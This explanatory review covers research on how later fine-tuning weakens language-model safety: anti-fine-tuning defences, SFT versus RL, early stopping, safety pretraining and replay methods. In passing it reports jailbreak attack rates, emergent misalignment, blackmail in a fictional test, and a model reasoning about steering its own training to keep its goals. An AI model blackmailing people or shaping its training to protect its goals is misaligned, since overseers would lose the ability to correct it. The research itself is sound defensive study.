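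Suppose a harmless task requires movement in a direction with a curvature of 1. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 100, a learning rate of 1/100 keeps training stable, and the model covers half the distance to the minimum in about 69 steps. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 1 million instead, the equivalent learning rate is one in a million, and the same progress takes about 693,000 steps. In practice, rounding can erase updates that small.

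SpecDef greatly enlarges a few components of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. These changes moved scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1 point. With strong enough settings, hostile fine-tuning broke down at every learning rate tested. However, its developers acknowledge that SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions", including harmless ones.

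They also prove that an attacker with enough skill and computing power can undo any of a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Such a defence would stop an ordinary customer from fine-tuning the model at all, but not a determined, well-funded attacker. They suggest that future versions could tie the steep directions to particular kinds of data, so that other training is unaffected.

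### Is the trade-off inherent?

Making safety hard to remove does not seem to inherently hinder harmless fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to what the defence protects. Hardened models have learned economics and school mathematics, and better settings reduced the loss of general ability. SpecDef does block harmless learning, but this is because its particular approach acts on training as a whole.

Separating harmful from harmless learning may still be difficult. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, training on harmful data and training on mathematics changed the weights in overlapping directions, so a defence that blocks certain directions could easily hinder both kinds of learning.

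The conflict is harder to avoid when a harmless task requires the change that the defence is meant to prevent. A security company may want to train a model to stop refusing legitimate requests, and a vaccine laboratory may need knowledge that could also help someone make a weapon. A defence could allow the security company's training only if it could tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Even that might not be enough for the laboratory, because harmless and harmful requests can require the same knowledge.

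## Does the method of later training change the damage?

The method seems to matter. When aligned models go on to learn mathematics or coding, RL usually changes their safety less than SFT. However, the main comparisons don't control for how much the models improved at the task, so some of RL's advantage may come from gentler training settings or from learning less. Stopping SFT early can prevent some kinds of harm, but on harmless data it may leave a model near its least safe point.

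### SFT, a KL penalty and RL compared

Elcock and colleagues trained four aligned Llama and Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. In SFT, the models learned from reference solutions. In RL, they wrote their own solutions, and a program rewarded correct answers or, for code, the share of tests passed. The team also tried SFT with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

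L = L<sub>SFT</sub> + β D<sub>KL</sub>(trained model ‖ starting model)

D<sub>KL</sub> is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, so a larger β holds the trained model closer to its starting point.

The team then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, social bias, agreement with users' mistaken opinions, and willingness to accept shutdown. Averaging over the two tasks gave 60 results for each method, one for each combination of model and aspect.

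| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change (points) | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Results that changed | 18 | 3 |
| Results that stayed about the same | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

A result counted as "about the same" if the data ruled out a change of more than 5 points. Of the SFT changes, 28 were improvements and 30 were declines, ranging from 26 points worse to 18 points better. The largest effects were on safety and attitudes to human control. All three changes under RL were in Llama-3.1-8B, which got better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up more facts.

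With the KL penalty, SFT fell somewhere in between. In a breakdown for two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points as β rose to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Unlike gradient surgery, which removes only the part of an update that opposes safety, the penalty limits helpful changes as well as harmful ones. It also acts on the task examples, so it could slow learning of the task.

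Elcock and colleagues report that RL improved task accuracy, but they give no figures for the gains under any of the methods, so it is hard to know whether the methods that changed alignment less also taught the models less. SFT also used a learning rate two to four times as high as RL did and more than twice as many training steps, and higher learning rates tend to cause more forgetting. They ran each combination of model, method and task only once. A fairer test would try several learning rates for each method and compare models that had reached the same task score.

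### Why RL might preserve refusals

RL probably has a smaller effect partly because it trains the model on answers the model already gives. Suppose a reference solution contains a word that the model would choose only once in 1,000 times. SFT raises the probability of that word every time it appears in the data. RL can raise it only after the model writes the word itself, which would take about 60 problems at 16 attempts per problem. SFT on the model's own correct answers would help show how much of the difference comes from the source of the answers rather than from RL itself.

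Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, developed a mathematical version of this idea. They assume that every reply follows one of a limited number of paths, such as refusing or solving a problem in a particular way. They also assume that the path alone determines the probability that the reply is correct, g, and the probability that it is safe, s. If RL maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible model takes path r with probability

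p<sub>new</sub>(r) = p<sub>old</sub>(r) e<sup>g(r)/β</sup> / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. RL therefore makes successful paths more common, but it can't add a path that the model never took. If w is e<sup>g/β</sup>, the share of safe replies changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average both refer to the starting model. If a path's success is independent of its safety, the covariance is zero and RL leaves safety unchanged.

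This can fail when safety and success are not independent. Suppose a model refuses a harmless security question 40% of the time, answers it correctly 30% of the time and answers it wrongly the other 30%. A refusal never earns a reward. If β is set so that success triples the weight of a path, the new weights are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and refusals fall from 40% to 0.4/1.6 = 25%. A model almost never refuses a school mathematics problem, so RL on mathematics has few refusals to discourage.

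A more basic weakness of the theory is that it finds the best model for each prompt separately. In a real model, the same weights produce the answers to mathematics problems and to harmful requests, which is how harmless training can weaken refusals. The theory leaves out this connection, so it can't explain why RL on mathematics would preserve refusals.

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit for cases where safety and success are not independent. The change in safety can't exceed the square root of the χ<sup>2</sup> divergence, a measure of how far the path probabilities have moved. But this limit can be too loose to be useful. If β is very small, as in the team's training (0.001 or less), the best possible model takes the most successful paths almost every time. If the starting model took those paths half the time, the χ<sup>2</sup> divergence is about 1, and the limit would allow safety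 to change by 100 percentage points.

### How much did the RL models learn?

The experiments compared six models trained with RL and two trained with SFT to the models they started from, using 1,418 harmful prompts. On average, the rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

Averaging the RL results hides a difference between aligned and base models. Three of the six RL models started from base models, and two of these improved the most. On BeaverTails, the largest set of prompts, their share of harmful replies fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one and 38.0% in the other. The three that started from aligned models all became slightly more harmful on that set, with increases of 0.6, 2.8 and 5.8 percentage points.

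The fairest comparison is between the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| | Harmful replies, BeaverTails (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9 | 81.6 | 13.3 |
| RL | 15.7 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| SFT, OpenThinker-32B | 27.5 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| SFT, s1.1-32B | 50.3 | 91.6 | 53.3 |

SFT did more harm, but it also taught the models far more mathematics. The SFT models were reasoning models that other teams had built, while Cho and colleagues trained the RL model on a small set of mathematics problems. The RL model may have stayed safer mainly because it changed so little. On the four smaller sets of harmful prompts, its rate rose or fell by at most 2.5 points.

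RL can also produce large gains with little increase in harmful replies. One RL model based on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, while its rate of harmful replies on BeaverTails rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%. But it started from a base model, which had no safety training to lose.

SFT doesn't always do as much harm as it did in those two reasoning models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,500 science questions with worked answers, and chose the settings that gave the best accuracy. The model's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1%, and its rate of harmful replies fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The data and settings can therefore matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

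### Differences that appear with more training

The choice of training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, seems to matter more as training goes on. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on the same tasks, using LoRA and the same learning rate throughout:

- ordinary SFT
- SFT with a KL penalty
- DPO, a form of preference training
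- ORPO, which combines SFT with preference training
- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt
- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, so that the model learns to associate such behaviour with the request

They tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about equally vulnerable under every objective. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, its vulnerability differed between objectives, with attack success rising fastest under SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and a mathematics accuracy of 60.0%. Inoculation prompting had a similar attack success rate of 9.3% but a much higher accuracy of 73.5%. The team found broadly similar patterns in four other models.

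Changes in the models' expressed personality took even longer to appear. In tests for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, answers showing these traits became clearly more common only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no measurable change. The models' scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed mostly stable.

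The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because DPO and ORPO learn from pairs of answers and the team included unsafe answers among the rejected ones. This extra safety training may partly explain ORPO's low attack success rate, although DPO had similar data and remained vulnerable.

The averages over all training budgets don't fit the overall conclusion very well either. On school mathematics, the average attack success rate was 11.5% with the KL penalty and 8.5% with ordinary SFT. On the other three tasks, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Including small budgets in the averages would hide differences that appear only at larger ones, but it wouldn't make the KL penalty look worse than SFT. The penalty may have been too weak to help, since its coefficient was 0.001, while the smallest that Elcock and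 colleagues tried was 0.05.

The number of tokens is also only a rough guide to when damage appears. Guo and colleagues found that training on just 100 harmless examples badly weakened the same Llama model's refusals when they updated all its weights, but barely affected refusals when they used LoRA. The objectives may seem to have similar effects after few tokens because a short LoRA run barely changes the model. With more aggressive training, their effects might differ much sooner.

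### Does stopping early help?

If a model learns the task before it becomes less safe, a developer can stop training in between. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested whether this happens in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on code with hidden security flaws, and copies of the same models on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about how it would treat someone who betrayed its trust, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

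The data teaches the model to give users insecure code, so it isn't harmless. Using the secure-code models as the baseline also subtracts any damage from fine-tuning on ordinary code. The results therefore show whether stopping early limits how much training on insecure code affects other behavior, but not whether it prevents harmless data from weakening refusals.

Only two of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one run, making seven cases in total. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned soon afterwards. At the last checkpoint (saved copy) without significant misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Stopping there avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90%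 of the task skill in five of the seven cases, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each stopping point after seeing the test results for the whole run, which a developer could do only by testing every checkpoint. They also counted a checkpoint as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so some of these checkpoints may have been slightly misaligned.

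Stopping training early did not work when the bad behaviour was closer to the harm that the test measured. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No stopping point avoided the misalignment while keeping 90% of the task skill. Customers who can't save checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. For GPT-4o, cutting the rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 97.7% of the task skill.

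The models that started out more aligned also fell further (r = −0.60), but this doesn't establish that better safety training makes later damage worse. A model with a high score has more room to fall, and if its first score was high partly by chance, a second measurement will tend to be lower even if the model hasn't changed. The correlation also doesn't show that these models ended up less aligned than the others. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

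Early stopping can fail to prevent damage from harmless data because the damage can occur early in training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models for five passes through each of several harmless datasets. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average. A developer who stopped after one pass could get a model that was both less safe and less accurate than one trained for longer. Similarly, most of the harm in the experiment by Qi and colleagues occurred in the first 10 steps.

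The apparent recovery depends partly on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was safer than its starting model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Some fine-tuned Qwen models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, as if answering a multiple-choice question, and the judge model labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The most reliable evidence therefore comes from tasks with longer answers, where the models still wrote coherent replies.

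Elcock and colleagues also doubt that early stopping can fully solve the problem. Some behaviours, such as agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, got worse early in SFT and then partly recovered, while others kept getting worse. Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint of its mathematics training and by 11.8 points at the end. No single stopping point would be best for every behaviour, so a developer would need to test several behaviours at each checkpoint.

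### When a model's values shape its training data

Because RL trains a model on its own answers, the model's existing habits and values affect what it can learn. If it always refuses a harmless request, RL has no useful answer to reward. If it never tries to cheat on a programming test, RL can't reward it for cheating. Earlier safety training could therefore either limit or improve what a model learns from later RL.

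A model might also influence its training deliberately. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, that training could reinforce a bad action and make it more likely in future. The goals it protected seemed to be ones it believed its developers wanted, but similar reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals. The transcripts came from evaluations, so they don't show whether such reasoning has changed what a model learned. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed during RL, from the model's habits of thinking about the test itself and seeking reward. They worry about it most during training, when it could help a model keep its goals from changing, and recommend looking for it throughout training, not only in the finished model.

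## Is safety more durable when it is taught during pretraining?

Models that learn about safety during pretraining have usually stayed safer after harmless fine-tuning than models whose safety training began later. The benefit comes from adding material, such as refusals and explanations of harm. Only deleting harmful text has sometimes left models less safe. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and results from larger models are mixed.

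### Rewriting, refusals and tags

The simplest way to make pretraining safer is to filter the data, so that the model never sees harmful text. Safety pretraining instead keeps the subject matter and changes its presentation. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and used four methods on the harmful ones:

- Rewriting: another model rewrote moderately harmful pages to keep the facts and explain the harm. A page of postcards showing lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child.
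- Refusals: the worst pages became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and gives reasons.
- Moral education: the team turned such dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- Tagging: the team inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, at about 5% of positions.

The marker is also useful after training. The team's generation method, SafeBeam, tracks several possible continuations of a reply and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

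The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. Every model then received the same instruction training, which included refusals, after which they all seemed similarly safe. Large differences appeared only when the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
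| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |

Unlike most studies, this experiment includes a comparison model without the earlier safety data. Adding safety data to pretraining improved the final result by 18.8 points, while filtering alone made it 5 points worse.

Tagging reduced the rate further to about 8%. When the team pretrained a model normally and introduced the tag only during instruction training, the rate was about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that tagging has to happen during pretraining. But normal pretraining also lacked the rewritten pages and refusals, which had brought the rate down to 20.0% without any tags. The timing of the tagging therefore probably explains only part of the difference between 8% and 30%.

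A model may not need safety pretraining of its own to be durably safe. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), an ordinary pretrained model learned from SafeLM, which Maini's team released. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, this student was safer than a copy with standard safety training. It was also substantially more capable than SafeLM, although that could reflect other differences in pretraining.

### When to begin

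Maini's team used safety data from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether a later start works better. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe text at first, then received the safety data after 20% or 60% of training. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

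Before any further training, the models that started safety training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest under ordinary text generation, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting safety training at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the best start time for ordinary text generation is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. It is 0% or 20% in the caption of the relevant graph, about 20% in the discussion of that graph, and 20% to 60% in the abstract. Only 20% appears in all three. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was still best.

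If introducing safety data 20% of the way through pretraining really was better than including it from the start, then the safety data in the first fifth left the model less safe after the same later training. That would be a rare direct example of earlier safety training doing harm. But the model that started later also saw less safety data in total, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the timing or the amount made the difference.

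Sam and colleagues respond that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. An intermediate amount could still be best. The error ranges for the attack rates come from sampling each model's answers several times, not from repeating the pretraining, so they don't show how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

The team suggests that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before safety lessons can have a lasting effect. If so, very early safety data teaches shallow rules that later training easily removes. They leave this hypothesis for future work.

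An early start did not make the models less capable on average:

| Start of safety data | Average of seven tests (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1 | 6.0 |

TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, accounts for most of the difference between the first and last rows. Without it, all four averages are within a point of each other. This would make sense if rewritten pages preserve facts that filtering removes. Models that started safety data at 0% or 20% also answered slightly more of the ordinary requests under standard text generation, so early safety data did not seem to cause over-refusal.

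### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, including stories in which AI deceives or attacks people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such writing affects how models behave, covering behaviour such as deception and power-seeking but not refusals.

They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they added synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These made up about 1% of the data. For another, they added a similar amount of text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained a third model on only the ordinary data, and for a fourth they removed most discussion of AI from the data.

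The main test has 2,671 questions, each offering two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. The team tested the models before and after identical post-training, which was SFT on about 2 million conversations followed by preference training. They also tried adding the synthetic text only during midtraining (about the last 10% of the base model's training) or in a short extra stage at the end.

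| Misaligned choices (%) | Base model | After post-training, "AI assistant" prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Good behaviour, last 10% | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Good behaviour, extra final stage | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
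| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad behaviour, last 10% | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Bad behaviour, extra final stage | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

Pretraining on text about good behaviour cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and most of that advantage remained after post-training. With the "AI assistant" prompt, the model given this text throughout got slightly worse during post-training, while the model given ordinary data got slightly better. Comparing each model before and after post-training would therefore make the extra text look unhelpful, even though the model that had it still finished 29 points ahead.

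Tice and colleagues say that adding the text late gives most of the benefit, but after post-training this depends on the prompt. Adding it in the last 10% gave 81% of the full improvement with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, but only about half with no system prompt. The extra final stage worked better than midtraining with about the same amount of synthetic text, so a late addition can be effective with a tenth of the material.

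A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% starting rate is weak evidence of bad values. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the questions. But misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on another 1,503 questions for which the team wrote no documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

The extra text lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. The model that had the text throughout showed the largest losses, 11 points on both easy science questions and physical common sense. The team trained each version only once because pretraining is expensive, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

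### Harmless training afterwards

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned their post-trained models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' choices stayed roughly as they were after post-training. If the models were elastic, their choices should have moved back towards those of the base models.

This test is useful mainly for the model pretrained on bad behaviour throughout, because post-training had cut its misaligned choices from about 51% to 27%, a drop large enough for a reversal to show. The model pretrained on good behaviour had barely changed during post-training, so a return to its base level would have been hard to see.

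The test was also fairly gentle, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions during midtraining and the code came from the same collection as their post-training data. Unfamiliar material might have changed them more. The team did not report whether the training weakened refusals.

The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. All four main models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and no version of the pretraining data consistently prevented this.

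### Why a cleaner start can end worse

Three sets of results suggest that a model with cleaner pretraining data can end up worse. The models in Maini's and Sam's experiments were less safe when trained only on safe text. In Tice's experiment, the model given text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining at first made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model. After post-training, it made fewer than both the ordinary model and the model whose data had most discussion of AI removed.

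The third example is about offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for toxic posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity, as it generates text, away from a direction associated with toxicity.

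| Toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts (0 to 100) | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better (a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88). With steering, the benefit of adding toxic data peaked at about 10% toxic data and then shrank.

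The proposed explanation is that a model has to represent something clearly before training can teach it to avoid it. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some must share directions in its internal space. Li, Chen and colleagues measure how far concept i overlaps with others by

E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and medical vocabulary had an overlap of 0.8, pushing a model 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units along the medical direction. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units, so the same correction would do less damage. (These numbers are invented.)

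The team first tested this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. The more common a pattern was in the training data, the less it overlapped with the others. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity were about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity when at least a fifth of the pretraining text came from 4chan.

That explanation fits the steering results better than the other results. The benefit under SFT was less than 2 points. The team also didn't fine-tune the models on harmless data afterwards, so the experiment shows that toxicity was easier to suppress, but not whether it stayed suppressed.

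It also doesn't fully explain Tice's results. Misaligned choices in the model pretrained on bad behaviour fell sharply in the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the share of documents about bad behaviour stayed the same. The model had therefore improved before post-training began, and the team has no clear explanation for this. When the same kind of text appeared only late in training, the models ended up worse than the ordinary one. The late addition was a tenth of the size, which might have been too little for the models to form a clear concept, but the experiment didn't test this.

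### Can filtering go far enough?

Filtering may also fail because it leaves related knowledge behind. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The model was allowed to say what a drug does, even if the effect was dangerous, but was supposed to refuse when asked which drug would cause a particular harm.

Removing all examples of the forbidden answers didn't stop the model from giving them. After harmless fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 43.2%, because the model had learned that a drug causes heart failure and could work backward from heart failure to the drug. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero, which suggests that exposure to harmful material isn't always necessary for safety, but the removal also reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

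Unlike in Maini's experiment, rewriting also did badly here, with a rate of 62.0%. The rewritten text described the outcome as dangerous but seems to have kept enough of the connection for the model to use. The model also had only 135 million parameters, and the rules of its world were much simpler than real judgments about harm.

The team's own method inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of pretraining text. The model learns to produce these verdicts as it writes and stops after an unsafe one. The attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning was only 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. The method also made attacks less successful in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text. However, models taught the verdicts only after pretraining also withstood harmless fine-tuning. Teaching them during pretraining gave additional protection only when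 the later training data was deliberately harmful.

### Documents about a model's principles

Anthropic has used a related method on its production models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on synthetic documents about the company's constitution, which states how its Claude models should behave. This training came after ordinary pretraining but before chat training, so it is closer to midtraining than to teaching safety from the start.

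With a large set of these documents, the rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%. The documents weren't about blackmail, so the model had generalized from them. In a separate experiment, models trained on the documents blackmailed less often if they answered questions about the constitution more accurately.

The team then prepared four versions of a small Claude model to check whether the improvement lasted through RL. One received only general SFT, mostly on harmless uses such as mathematics and coding. Another was trained on the constitution documents before receiving the same SFT. The other two were trained on the documents and then received SFT more closely focused on safety or values. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that were better aligned before RL stayed better aligned throughout it.

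But this RL used tasks designed to make the models less harmful, so its success is weak evidence about RL on mathematics or coding, where no reward depends on safe behaviour. The general SFT before this RL is closer to harmless fine-tuning, and the documents still helped after it, although the SFT data also included a small amount of safety material. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good RL, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

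Independent tests have found a weaker effect under RL. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping company whose AI assigns work to crews. One set of documents described an AI that follows a charter of fair rules, and another an AI that always chooses the cheapest crew. The later training examples were ambiguous because the fair choice was also the cheapest.

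After SFT on these examples, the Gemma-4-26B-A4B model trained on the charter documents was 34 points more likely to follow the charter than one trained on unrelated text. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. The RL data never contradicted the charter, so training on compatible examples can still weaken what a model learned earlier.

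A small amount of contradictory data did much more damage. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of test cases after training on 190 million tokens of documents and 8,192 ambiguous examples. When the team changed 164 of those examples to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it in conversation.

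The effect also appeared in models trained to prefer the cheapest crew, not only in those taught good principles. When 2% of the later examples favoured the charter, these models chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. The task is artificial, and the team ran most combinations only once. But Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI research by Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason.

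## Where should safety training go in the pipeline?

For a developer who controls the later training, the best-supported choice is to teach safety first and keep a little safety data in the later stages. In one set of tests on harmless data, the best methods of this kind kept attack success below 2% and lowered task accuracy by less than 3 points. Putting safety training last also works, but can badly damage reasoning if the safety data contains only refusals. People who receive a finished model can add safety back after fine-tuning it. If they also have its base model, they can train the task there and transfer the result to the finished model. No one has directly compared these arrangements on the same model and data.

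### Safety training last

If safety training comes last, no later training can erode it, but it may erode what the model learned before. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main example was s1.1-32B, one of the SFT reasoning models in the earlier comparison with RL. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long chains of thought.

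| | Harmful replies (%) | Average reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, the starting point | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8 | 56.3 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful replies, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain preserved most of the reasoning gain but left the model less safe than the Qwen model it came from. The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance during safety training, so the tax is a kind of forgetting in which safety is the later task.

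Some of the loss may come from the form of the data rather than from learning to refuse. Every DirectRefusal example teaches the model to think briefly, and the safety stage contained no mathematics or science to help it maintain longer reasoning. Training a copy of the model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would separate the two effects, but the team did not run this test.

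The experiment is also harsher than the safety-last training it imitates. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a late RL stage that aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The experiment left out the aim of refining reasoning.

SafeChain lowered some models' scores more than others'. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by only 1 point. SafeChain also improved safety less there, reducing harmful replies from 50.7% to 42.1%. The team suggests that the score fell so little because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled the model's own output. In LIMO-32B, the GPQA score fell by 8 points after SafeChain, and harmful replies rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

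Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that build safety datasets that include reasoning, and one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. That seems to conflict with the results for DirectRefusal, although a short argument about why a request is harmful may teach something that a fixed phrase doesn't.

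*SAVeR²* proposes a brief SFT stage on reasoning about safety, followed by RL on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies reduced the loss of general ability to a slight one.

Anyone with the model's weights and some safety data can do safety training last. In the s1.1-32B experiment, it took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 processors. But a customer who updates a model every month would have to repeat the safety training and check for lost skills each time.

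### Safety training first, with reminders

The alternative is to teach safety first and protect it while the model learns the task. Continual learning researchers have developed many methods for this, and Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared six of them in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained base models on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the models on school mathematics, film reviews or code.

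Dark Experience Replay (DER) did best overall, in the team's judgement. It stores a few safety prompts together with the scores that the aligned model gave to every possible next token. During later training, it minimizes

L = L<sub>task</sub> + λ × average of ‖f<sub>θ</sub>(x) − z‖<sup>2</sup>

where x is a stored prompt with its refusal, z is the set of stored scores, and f<sub>θ</sub>(x) is the set of scores from the model now in training. Ordinary replay of safety examples only reminds a model which word came next in a refusal. The stored scores also record how likely the aligned model found all the other words.

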